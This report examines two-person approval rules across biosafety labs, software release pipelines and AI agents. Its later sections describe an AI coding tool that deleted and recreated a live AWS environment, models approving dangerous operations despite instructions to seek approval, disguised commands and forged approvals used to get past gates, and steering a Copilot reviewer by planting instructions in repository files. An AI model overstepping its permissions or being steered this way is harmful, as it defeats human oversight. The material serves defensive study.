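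Another objection was that pairing people took a lot of resources and was especially difficult for small laboratories, according to participants in the consultation described in NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). However, The Scientist's *How to fix biosecurity?* describes a small contract laboratory, with about 30 staff and in the same Maryland city as USAMRIID, that used both a two-person rule and cameras.

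Critics also doubted that an observer would see a theft. A researcher can hide a vial, or a smear too small to see, from a colleague at the next bench. This is a good reason not to rely on a second person to protect the microbes themselves. The argument is weaker when someone needs the laboratory's equipment for hours to grow, purify and dry them, as the Justice Department believes happened in 2001. A thief could do that work elsewhere, but Ivins himself told investigators that the spores in the letters were not "garage" spores.

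The Research Council's committee decided that nobody should work alone where a risk assessment showed a need for rescue, and that security should rest on controlling and recording access. NSABB opposed a national reliability programme because it feared driving good researchers away and thought the threat was probably very small. Both bodies reported before the Justice Department published its full summary of the case in February 2010, and NSABB said it had not been briefed on the investigation's findings about staff reliability. NSABB's later guidance, as summarised by the Virtual Biosecurity Center, left each institution to consider two-person rules and video after assessing the risks.

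Cameras have weaknesses too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that neither video nor the two-person rule was effective as laboratories then practised them, though it thought video worth improving. Live monitoring needs someone who can recognise illicit work on a screen. Recordings are cheaper, but some laboratories kept them for only a few weeks. The first anthrax letter came to light almost four weeks after Ivins's first run of late evenings, so any recordings of those evenings might already have been erased. Cameras may still deter misuse. The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* quotes the view that the culprit would probably not have been inclined to prepare the material in the Army laboratory under video monitoring.

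A narrower rule could require a colleague's presence, or a manager's advance permission, only outside working hours. Applying it to Ivins in the first seven months of 2001 would have taken about 75 minutes of someone else's time a month. It would take much more time in a laboratory where experiments regularly run through the night.

US rules do not require a second person to be present in these laboratories. Anyone with access to select agents must pass a federal background check, and laboratories must log every entry to the areas where they keep these agents. Fewer than 1 per cent of applicants failed the check in the data given to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In October 2012, a revision of the rules put the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, in a separate group called Tier 1. A laboratory must assess people's suitability before giving them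 access to Tier 1 agents and keep monitoring it afterwards. It must also give staff a way to report concerns about themselves or each other, and keep at least three physical barriers around the agents.

These rules give one person a strong veto over access. Each institution's responsible official can suspend a researcher's access immediately, as can federal regulators, and the researcher can appeal afterwards. The veto works only if somebody reports a concern to the official. Participants in NSABB's consultation worried that reporting a colleague could damage a career and undermine trust within a small team.

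### Live anthrax sent out as dead

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps to enforce these rules, mishandled anthrax in its own laboratories. Scientists in a level 3 laboratory treated the bacteria with acid, put a little of the result on plates to check for growth, and saw none after a day. They then passed material to colleagues in laboratories with fewer precautions. A week later they found bacteria growing on a plate left in the incubator. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill.

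A year later the Army learned that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax spores for about a decade. Dugway irradiated the spores to kill them and tested a sample of each batch before supplying it for research and for checking detection equipment. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew anthrax from one of the irradiated samples. Investigators then found live spores in 17 of the 33 irradiated batches still in Dugway's stores. The Pentagon identified nearly 200 laboratories that had received suspect material, some of them from other recipients.

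Nobody had to override a refusal in either case, because the tests had given no reason to refuse. A negative test on a small sample proves less than it seems to. Suppose ten spores survive in a batch and a scientist tests 5 per cent of it. If each spore has the same independent chance of being in the sample, the probability that the sample contains none of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The test therefore misses the live spores at least 60 per cent of the time. It can also miss live spores that are in the sample, because damaged spores may recover and grow only after the test has ended. A second scientist looking at the same clean plate would also approve the batch, just as the second and third approvers at Citibank accepted the same wrong entry.

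In 2017 regulators changed the evidence a laboratory needs before it considers a select agent dead. The laboratory must first validate its method with growth tests showing that it reliably kills the agent under the conditions in which the laboratory will use it, and must then follow that method for every batch. If Dugway had tested its radiation dose this way on the largest number of spores it intended to irradiate, it could have discovered that some survived.

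A signed certificate records the agent, the date and the method, and a copy must accompany the material. This ties the approval to a particular batch, so a recipient can refuse anything that arrives without a certificate. The recipient still cannot independently verify the claim, and a certificate for a badly validated method would look the same as any other. Many laboratories could have made Dugway's mistake. GAO counted 21 incidents of incomplete inactivation in the United States between 2003 and 2015, and thought there had probably been more.

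### Who can refuse an experiment

The best chance to prevent a dangerous experiment comes before anyone enters the laboratory, when reviewers can refuse it. At US institutions that receive federal money for genetic engineering, the main check is the institutional biosafety committee. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires these committees to have at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. Researchers need the committee's approval before they start riskier work, and members may not review projects they take part in.

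A single member usually cannot refuse on the committee's behalf. If five members decide by majority, three must object to block a proposal, so two outsiders who object can lose the vote, although their objection should appear in the minutes. USAMRIID's committee in 2010 consisted of its own scientists, a representative of the Army clinic on the base and one outside virologist.

Institutions doing level 3 or 4 work must also appoint a biosafety officer, who sits on the committee, inspects laboratories and reports problems. Many let the officer stop unsafe work immediately. This partly makes up for the committee's main limitation, that it approves a written plan but sees little of what researchers do afterwards. But the officer works for the institution whose projects he or she may have to stop, and needs a manager's support if an important researcher objects.

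An outside regulator can stop work without being overruled by the institution it regulates. Williams's *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research* reports that research on dangerous pathogens at USAMRIID stopped in 2019 after CDC inspectors found lapses in biosafety. The Army could not overrule CDC, because the institute could not legally work with select agents without CDC's approval.

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed a stronger role for the committees. Its draft policy, published in *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend NIH's rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period closed on 19 October.

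### The ban on funding dangerous research

Funders can refuse by withholding money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to pause or review work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or kill more people. NIH's director announced the permanent policy on 28 July 2026 and called it the first explicit federal prohibition of such research (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

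The policy bars federal funding for seven categories of experiment, according to the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* (2026). They include making pathogens more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. The policy seems to cover every pathogen, while earlier rules applied only to listed ones. An institution that breaks it can lose its federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

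An independent board will review any project that might fall into a banned category, replacing the funding agencies' own reviews. This separates funding from safety review, since an agency that wants a project to succeed is badly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous. However, researchers and universities must identify the risky projects themselves before they apply for money. The board may never see a project if the researcher fails to recognise a danger or chooses not to mention it.

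The critics include scientists who support stricter control. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter rules, told the journal that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also reports fears that the vague wording will make the rules more complicated. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

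The pause gives these complaints some support. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. Clear guidance would matter a great deal, because a researcher who cannot tell what the board will forbid may drop a useful experiment without asking.

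The ban applies only to federally funded research. The administration wants Congress to pass a law to control privately funded work. Until then, a company that uses its own money does not need the board's permission, though it must still follow the select-agent rules if its microbes are on the list.

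## Code review and release when an AI tool writes the code

A change to a program is text that has no effect until a computer runs it, so a colleague can read all of it first. This makes a second approval more practical in software than on a trading floor or in a sealed laboratory, and many companies require one for every change. The rule depends on the author and the reviewer being different people, but AI tools can now write, review and release a change at one developer's request.

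### From a commit to a running service

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to change how the shop calculates refunds. The shop keeps its source code in a repository, which also stores every earlier version. She edits a copy on her own machine and saves the result as a commit, a snapshot of the code with her name on it. She uploads the commit to a separate branch, a parallel line of versions, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commit into the main branch. The shop builds its product from the main branch.

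Once a colleague has approved the pull request, a build system turns the source code into a runnable program and signs it. A deployment system then starts the program on the shop's servers.

| Step | What one insider could do alone | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Write anything, even under a colleague's name | Nothing yet, but the commit is not on the main branch, and the repository can record which account uploaded it |
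| Review | Merge a change without approval, or alter it after approval | A protected branch that requires approval of the final version |
| Build | Build the program from different source code | A central build system that the developer cannot alter |
| Signing | Sign a program that the build system did not make | A signing key that only the build system can use |
| Deployment | Start an unreviewed program on the servers | A check that refuses any program without the right signed record |

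Each control depends on the later ones. A careful review of the refund change achieves nothing if the developer can copy a different program straight to the servers.

### Protected branches and two-party review

The repository's server enforces the rules for changing a protected branch, so a developer cannot skip them from her own machine. These rules usually require each pull request to have at least one approval from someone other than its author.

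If any one of ten colleagues can approve a change, it is blocked only if all ten decline. On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, a reviewer can object more strongly by formally requesting changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves or someone with enough authority dismisses the review. The dismissal appears on the pull request, so others can see the override. An organisation can also require approval from a particular team, a feature listed in GitHub's *December '25 enterprise roundup* (2025). The shop could require its payments team to approve any change to refunds, so the developer could not get a friend in another department to approve it instead.

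The most detailed public rules for protected branches are in Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry standard that lists version 1.2 as current. Of its four levels for source code, level 1 requires a version control system, and level 2 requires a reliable history that records who made each change. At level 3, the system must also enforce the organisation's own rules on its protected branches. Level 4, added to the draft in April 2025 (SLSA, 2025), requires two trusted people to agree to every change on those branches.

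SLSA's *Source* rules out several ways of bypassing review. Approval must cover the final version, so a developer cannot get a harmless change approved and then add to it. An approval applies only to one repository and branch, and the system must clearly show reviewers what the change would do. Nobody may rewrite the branch's history to remove an earlier version.

An administrator can still switch the rules off, but the standard records which controls were in force for each version. If the shop's administrator suspends review for an hour to merge something, the branch no longer counts as continuously protected and has to start again from a later version. Customers can see the gap if they check the record, but the standard cannot ensure that they do.

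### Google's check before a program runs

Google links the reviewed code to the running program with a control called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that starts programs on Google's servers. Google (2019) explained that the check rejects any program that lacks the right records or has not followed the required process. In a fuller description, last updated in May 2024, Google describes the control as protection against both dishonest employees and intruders who have taken over an employee's account.

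At least one engineer other than the author must approve most changes to Google's source code, and a system's owners must approve changes to it. A central build system then produces the program in an environment that the employees who order the build cannot access. It signs a certificate of the program's origin, called provenance, which lists the source code, the build settings and a fingerprint of the finished program. Altering the program afterwards would invalidate the signature.

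Every service at Google runs under an identity, which other services check before they hand over data. When someone asks Borg to start a program, Borg checks with Binary Authorization before issuing the credentials for that identity. If the program does not meet the service's policy, Borg does not start it, even if the person asking is otherwise authorised to run the service.

The default policy covers settings as well as code. Otherwise, an insider at the shop could run the reviewed refund program unchanged but set its refund limit to a million pounds. Changing a policy is also a code change that needs review, so an insider cannot quietly weaken the policy before deploying.

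Google acknowledges gaps in the check. Services without access to sensitive data may have looser policies, and an approved exception can turn the check off. Google often lacks the same review controls for code written outside the company. It also uses other controls for some machine-learning work, where developers try new versions too quickly for a person to review each one first.

### Breaking the glass at Google

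Blocking every unreviewed program would be dangerous during an outage, when engineers may need to run a repair within minutes. Google therefore lets a developer add an emergency flag that bypasses the check. The flag also works if Binary Authorization fails and would otherwise block everything.

A single developer can still override the rule, but has to give a reason. The system logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies both the team that owns the service and Google's central security team. Notifying the security team matters most if the insider belongs to the owning team or has a friendly manager there.

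A separate process checks running programs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to any that don't comply with the current policy, including those started in an emergency. This stops a temporary repair from becoming permanent without anyone noticing. This check would be stronger if emergency programs stopped automatically after a few hours unless a second engineer had reviewed them, but a repair might then fail overnight because nobody had answered the review request.

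The alarm also comes after the program has started, so a program that copies customers' data could finish before the security team reads the notification. For the most sensitive data, an organisation could ask a second person to approve the emergency request, which takes much less time than reviewing the code.

### The xz backdoor

Many open-source projects have only one or two maintainers. One was xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, which Lasse Collin had maintained for years, largely alone and unpaid. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

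In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases of xz with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that accepts remote logins loads code from xz, so the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine without logging in.

Jia Tan split the backdoor between two places. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instructions that extracted it and built it into the program were only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributors download. Anyone who read the repository would have seen unreadable test files, which are normal in a compression project, and no code that used them in an attack.

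Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He announced it on a public mailing list on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not their widely used stable versions.

xz had no rule that a second maintainer must approve a release, so Jia Tan did not have to override anyone. A protected branch alone would not have helped much, because the decisive instructions were never committed to the repository. If a trusted build system had produced each archive from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to commit those instructions there, where others could read them. Two-party review would then have given Collin a chance to object, if he had the time and could tell what the test files were for.

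Level 4 is hard for a project like this to reach. With two maintainers, every change waits whenever one of them is away, and a lone maintainer cannot comply at all. Recruiting a second maintainer quickly is risky too, since that is how xz was compromised. The rule relies on a count of trusted persons, and someone who spends two years earning trust, or who runs several convincing accounts, may be counted as one or even two of them.

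Companies that use such projects cannot rely on their own reviews either. Google says that when it imports outside code, it verifies things such as whether the code is "the latest version", but for those five weeks the latest version of xz contained the backdoor.

npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, lets maintainers upload a release and approve it separately with two-factor authentication, such as a password and a security key. According to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, since November 2026 one approval can cover a batch of packages but applies only to the exact versions shown. This makes it harder for a thief with a stolen password to publish something. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, because both factors belong to the same person.

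### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In mid-December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, used the company's AI coding tool Kiro to make changes to a live system, and the system went down. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times account in which engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the tool as an extension of the person using it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required for such changes.

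Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

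Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the same system. But an engineer who types a delete command has chosen to delete something, whereas Kiro, given a broad task and left to work without interruption, may choose a step she would have refused. An unnamed senior employee quoted by the newspaper called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable" for this reason.

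The two accounts are compatible on the point that matters most for a veto: Kiro inherited overly broad access and could use it without anyone else's agreement. In its reply, Amazon did not dispute the report that no second approval was needed, and the safeguards it added afterwards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder also mentions staff training, and considers it awkward for Amazon's explanation that the company introduced these measures only after the incident.

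Kiro's default request for authorisation could not have replaced that peer review, because it goes to the engineer who set the task, and users can configure which actions the tool may take. A check like Google's might not have helped either, because it examines programs before they start, and Kiro was deleting something that already existed. The engineer's direct access to the live system let changes bypass code review, so AWS needed a separate check on that access.

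The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

Amazon's retail website had four serious outages in a single week in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was for. The senior vice-president responsible promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

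Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to get two reviews for each change to 335 critical retail systems. Both accounts could be true if the rule applied to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than one limited to AI-written code, because a reviewer often cannot tell whether an AI tool wrote a change.

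### Approving your own agent's work

Suppose the developer at the shop asks an AI agent to rewrite the refund calculation. The agent opens a pull request under its own name, and she approves it. The repository shows an author and a different reviewer, but the same person requested and approved the change. A dishonest developer could ask for a change that sends refunds to her own account and then approve it herself.

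Her review can still catch honest mistakes, because she did not write the code and may notice errors that the agent missed. But she may also share the agent's misunderstanding, because the agent worked from her instructions, and her review offers no protection if she wants the harmful change herself.

On branches that require approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the developer who asked its coding agent, Copilot, to write the change. A colleague has to approve the change before anyone can merge it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that the rule is meant to keep the review independent. In a repository that doesn't require approvals, the developer can still merge Copilot's work alone.

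| Who wrote the change | Who approves it | Does the approval count on GitHub? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | The same developer | No |
| A developer | A colleague | Yes |
| Copilot, at a developer's request | The same developer | No |
| Copilot, at a developer's request | A colleague | Yes |
| A developer | Copilot | Only if an administrator has allowed it |
| Copilot | Copilot | Apparently, if an administrator has allowed it |

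The rule works because GitHub has a record of who gave Copilot the task. If a developer runs another company's agent through a separate account, GitHub's records may show only that one account wrote the change and another approved it. An organisation that allows such agents needs to record who runs each one and exclude that person's approval of its changes.

SLSA is stricter in one respect. It defines a trusted person as a human, so two people must review a change that an agent uploads. The developer who gave the agent the task could presumably be one of them, but GitHub does not require her to read what Copilot wrote. In a repository that requires one approval, her colleague may be the only person who has read the change, whereas two people would have read a change she wrote herself.

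GitHub also has a safeguard at the build step. Repositories often run automatic jobs, called workflows, to test each change. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets, and an agent could alter a job to send them elsewhere. By default, workflows on Copilot's changes don't run until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that this wait slows down testing, so administrators have been able to remove it since March 2026.

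### When the reviewer is also an agent

AI tools now do a large share of code review and write some products entirely. Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub by March 2026, ten times its usage at launch the previous April, according to Mobrief's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026). Goldberg (2026) reports in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of agents wrote every line of a program that imitates AWS services on a developer's own computer. GitHub said in a 30 November post, reproduced by Releasebot, that human reviewers can't read every line of the growing volume of code that agents write.

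Agents may review each other's changes on GitHub. In August 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot could give full reviews to pull requests from its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). Until then, automatic reviews of those pull requests had been limited. GitHub also removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines per review.

The following month, GitHub gave Copilot the ability to approve pull requests. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a human reviewer's. The announcement makes no exception for changes that Copilot's own agent wrote.

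If an administrator has allowed Copilot's approvals to count and only one approval is required, a developer can write a change, get Copilot to approve it and merge it without involving another person. If Copilot also wrote the change, the code may reach the main branch without any person having read it. GitHub doesn't count the developer's own approval, but that rule gives little protection here because she can use Copilot's instead.

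A dishonest developer can also influence the reviewer. GitHub lets teams give Copilot written instructions in repository files, for example to explain which unusual patterns are intentional. Copilot reads these files from the branch under review rather than the protected main branch, which lets a team test new instructions before merging them. It also means she could add a line saying that refunds above the normal limit are intentional, and Copilot would read it while judging her change. Administrators could reduce this risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files, so that a person has to look at any pull request that changes them.

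Copilot would not count as a trusted person under SLSA. SLSA does let an organisation grant a "trusted robot" a permanent exception to its rules, for instance to move code between repositories, but only if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A reviewer that takes instructions from the author's own branch does not fit this requirement well, even if nobody can alter the underlying software.

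Accuracy is another limit. GitHub offers three levels of Copilot review, which combine the findings of several AI reviewers:

| Level | AI reviewers | Share of real problems found | Share of findings that were real | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | 57% | 69% | $0.19 | 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 | 61% | 75% | $1.18 | 4 minutes |
| Max | 8 | 67% | 73% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

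GitHub compared Copilot's findings with those of other agents and people to estimate what share of the problems Copilot found. The estimate leaves out flaws that everyone missed, so the true share is probably lower. Most of the problems were presumably honest mistakes, which authors don't try to hide.

The company explains the value of several reviewers with a calculation. If each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a bug and they work independently, two will find it 84 per cent of the time and three 94 per cent. By the same formula, eight would find it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whereas Max, which has eight reviewers, found 67 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is illustrative, and Max discards some findings when combining them, but the gap suggests that the reviewers tend to miss the same bugs.

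GitHub acknowledges that each model has its own blind spots, so it mixes models from different companies. In one test, combining an OpenAI model with an Anthropic model raised the share of critical bugs found from 61.3 to 66.2 per cent, with the cost unchanged at $3 per pull request. That is a useful gain, but the combination still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

A dishonest developer can also exploit chance variation between reviews. Suppose each Max review independently has a 67 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, and Copilot approves whenever it does not. If she requests three reviews of the same change, she has a 1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. Earlier objections stay on the pull request, but she could close it and open a new one. An organisation that accepts Copilot's approvals should therefore carry objections over to any later version of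 the change and decide for itself which level of review applies.

By default, Copilot only leaves review comments, which do not block a merge. GitHub describes a setting that lets it supply a missing approval but none that lets it formally request changes, so its objections are not binding.

A safer arrangement would let a critical finding from Copilot block the merge until a colleague had looked at it, but would never let Copilot's approval replace a person's. This would delay some honest work, since Max reports on average 0.75 high-severity findings per review. But developers fixed about three-quarters of the critical ones, so most of those delays would probably be worthwhile.

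## Approvals for actions by AI agents

A code change can wait for a reviewer, but when an AI agent deletes a file or pays an invoice, the effect is immediate. An approval gate for agents therefore has to intercept actions before they take effect, and it may have to allow or block hundreds of them a day.

### From a model's output to an action

A language model only produces text. A program called a harness turns that text into actions, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result before planning the next one.

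To act, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message such as "pay $100 to account 17". The harness reads the message and runs the matching program. The harness is a natural place for a gate because it can hold a call until someone approves it.

A developer can also instruct the model to ask for approval before it does anything dangerous, but the harness doesn't enforce this instruction. If the model overlooks it or judges that it doesn't apply, the harness carries out the tool call like any other.

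In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Jing, an independent researcher in China, tested how much protection comes from telling a model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Jing gave this instruction to three models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI and put 150 cases to each model five times. The models permitted openly dangerous operations in 78.1 per cent of their readable decisions (349 of 447). The figure rose to 94.7 per cent when the danger was disguised.

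Jing's headline results count a request for approval as if someone had granted it, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. The 78.1 per cent therefore probably includes cases in which a model did ask first, as instructed. This makes it a harsh measure of the models' obedience, but a reasonable measure of how little the instruction protects when no independent person answers the request.

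The models were also inconsistent, even though Jing used the setting that should make their answers most repeatable. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases. An agent refused by such a model could ask again and might be approved.

### A gate outside the model

Jing then built a system that takes the decision away from the model and divides the work among four roles:

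- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate compares it with 17 written rules, and then allows it, denies it or asks a person.
- The executor holds the actual power to change files and run commands. It rechecks each approval before it acts.
- The auditor regularly reads the record of all this and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is an ordinary program, so it gives the same answer to the same action under the same rules, whichever model proposed the action. The agent has no write access to the gate, its rules or the record.

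Jing tried the design on 313 cases:

| Kind of case | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Whether the agent can still do its job |
| Openly dangerous actions | 74 | Whether the gate recognises plain danger |
| Disguised dangerous actions | 122 | Whether the gate can be fooled |
| Altered, forged or reused approvals | 31 | Whether an approval covers only what the approver saw |
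| Faults, such as a missing rule file | 32 | Whether the system fails closed |

Eight variants of the system faced these cases, from one with no gate at all to the version Jing would deploy. The main comparison uses the 117 disguised actions that could really have run on the test computer:

| Variant | Attacks that succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 51 | 43.6% |
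| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a check of the exact file | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same with a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

A sandbox is a part of the operating system that confines a program to certain files, whatever the program tries to access. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the other controls. The sandbox accounts for about a quarter of the total fall from 115 successful attacks to 9, and the text-checking gate accounts for 64 attacks. The gate's larger share partly reflects the order in which Jing added the controls, since the sandbox might have stopped many of the same attacks by itself. In a separate test, Jing ran 88 dangerous actions with and without the real sandbox, which blocked 45 that went ahead without it.

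Approval gates and sandboxes fail in different ways. A gate depends on a correct interpretation of what a command would do, so a cleverly disguised command can get through. A sandbox limits what the command can reach, without interpreting it.

The deployed version denied 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1 per cent, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 22 per cent. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of permitted folders was shorter than the gate's. An organisation could avoid many of these denials by making the two lists match.

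### Approving exact bytes, once

In Jing's first version, an approval covered a description of the intended action, so an agent could get a harmless script approved, replace the file and run the replacement. Jing tried seven variations of this attack against a decoy file, and two deleted it.

The gate now records a fingerprint of the file's exact bytes, and both the gate and the executor recalculate it before the file runs. None of the seven variations ran after this change. With the executor's check, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of the 31 cases of tampered approvals, up from 61.3 per cent without it.

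Tying an approval to a script's exact bytes is still not enough if the agent can use the approval twice. A script that empties a certain folder may be harmless on Monday, but the same script would delete the accounts on Friday if someone had put them there in the meantime. An earlier version of the system blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an approval. Jing made each approval valid for a single use, which raised the share blocked to 100 per cent. The executor itself records that it has used an approval, so a failure later in the process cannot leave the approval open for reuse.

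Jing found these faults and two others by running attacks, after reviewing the design had revealed none of them. One of the others was a programming error that denied every request of certain kinds, which made the system look safer than it was. The other caused entries to vanish from the record when more than one process wrote to it at once. About 10 per cent of entries were lost with two processes and 31 per cent with eight, and a missing entry can hide an override. Locking the file stopped the losses in Jing's tests but made each write about four and a half times slower.

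One limit of the results is that the comparison of variants used a simulation in place of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that properly tested it, the sandbox stopped 61 and let five (7.6 per cent) take effect. The simulation had produced almost the same rate, but it had not predicted any of those five.

Jing also excluded collusion between agents, and assumed that an attacker cannot alter the gate, its rules or the record. All the tests ran on one computer with one operating system. The gate sends some decisions to a person, but the study did not test how well people make them. An approval tied to exact bytes is of little use if the approver's screen shows something else, as happened at Bybit.

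### Who may sign and who may pay

When several agents are involved, one may pass on a message, another may have the authority to approve, and a third may operate the payment program. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models these roles as three separate structures, so access to one does not imply access to the others.

Their example is a $100 expense claim that, according to the official records, nobody has approved. A relay agent delivers a message stating that the claim is approved. The rule requires signatures from two of three managers, here called Ana, Ben and Chloe. A payment agent reads the message and asks the payment program for $100. Before it pays, the program checks three things:

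- The signatures refer to this claim and this payment.
- They are recent enough.
- They come from at least two of the three managers, with repeated signatures from one manager counting once.

The relay agent cannot supply a signature, however many times it repeats the message.

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest group whose signatures are enough. If Q stands for any such group, the cut is

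κ = min |Q|.

Here the groups are Ana and Ben, Ana and Chloe, Ben and Chloe, and all three together, so κ = 2. An attacker has to corrupt two managers to get a false claim paid. If one signature were enough, κ would be 1.

For a k-of-n threshold, the authority cut is k and the blocking set has n − k + 1 members, so the two always add up to n + 1, which is four with three managers. A 3-of-3 rule would force an attacker to corrupt all three managers, but any one of them could then hold up a genuine claim.

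The cut is meaningful only if each signer has a separate credential. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are agents that one administrator controls, that administrator can supply all three signatures. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", much as a developer can approve code that her own agent wrote. A payment program could guard against this by counting the people who control the agents instead of the agents.

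Zhu and colleagues also tested how models behave when the signatures are invalid. Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 54.2 per cent of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1 per cent, GPT-5.4 in 0.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool carried out none of these requests because it checked every signature, so this result confirms the tool's design and is not a finding about the models. An organisation can therefore use a model that often makes requests it shouldn't, as long as every request has to pass the check.

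The check cannot verify that a signed claim is true. In a test with Llama alone, false claims never succeeded when the number of corrupted signers was below the threshold and always succeeded once it was reached. Signs of authority also influenced some models without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. In one experiment, Claude and Nemotron were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when a false claim came with an authenticated source and delegated authority. The increase was similar for true claims.

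Stricter rules could also stop a model from taking justified actions. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude took only 0.8 per cent of the justified actions. All these tasks were artificial, so the rates may not apply to real payments.

### Dividing duties between agents

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness developed at Amazon that divides duties among agents by limiting what each one can reach. A person writes the first grant, a list of what an agent may do. That agent can start others and give them some of its permissions, but it cannot enlarge its own grant. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that a new agent's grant never exceeds that of the agent that started it. The proof does not cover people, who can widen a grant later.

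Several pairs of duties then go to different holders:

| One holder | Another holder | What the split is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a build script | A person approves its exact bytes | An agent running instructions that nobody has read |
| An agent writes and compiles a program | Another agent runs it but cannot change it | Planted text in the first agent's material leading straight to harmful code that runs |
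| An agent reads private files | Another agent uses the internet | Private data leaking out |
| An agent reads an untrusted web page | Another agent acts on the answer | Instructions hidden in the page taking over an agent with power to act |

In the last arrangement, the reading agent has no files or internet access and cannot take actions. A program asks it one question, such as whether a page reports a certain fault, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Even if a hostile page takes over the reading agent completely, it can only choose among these three answers, which limits its influence to at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per question. The page can still cause a wrong answer, but it cannot insert a new instruction.

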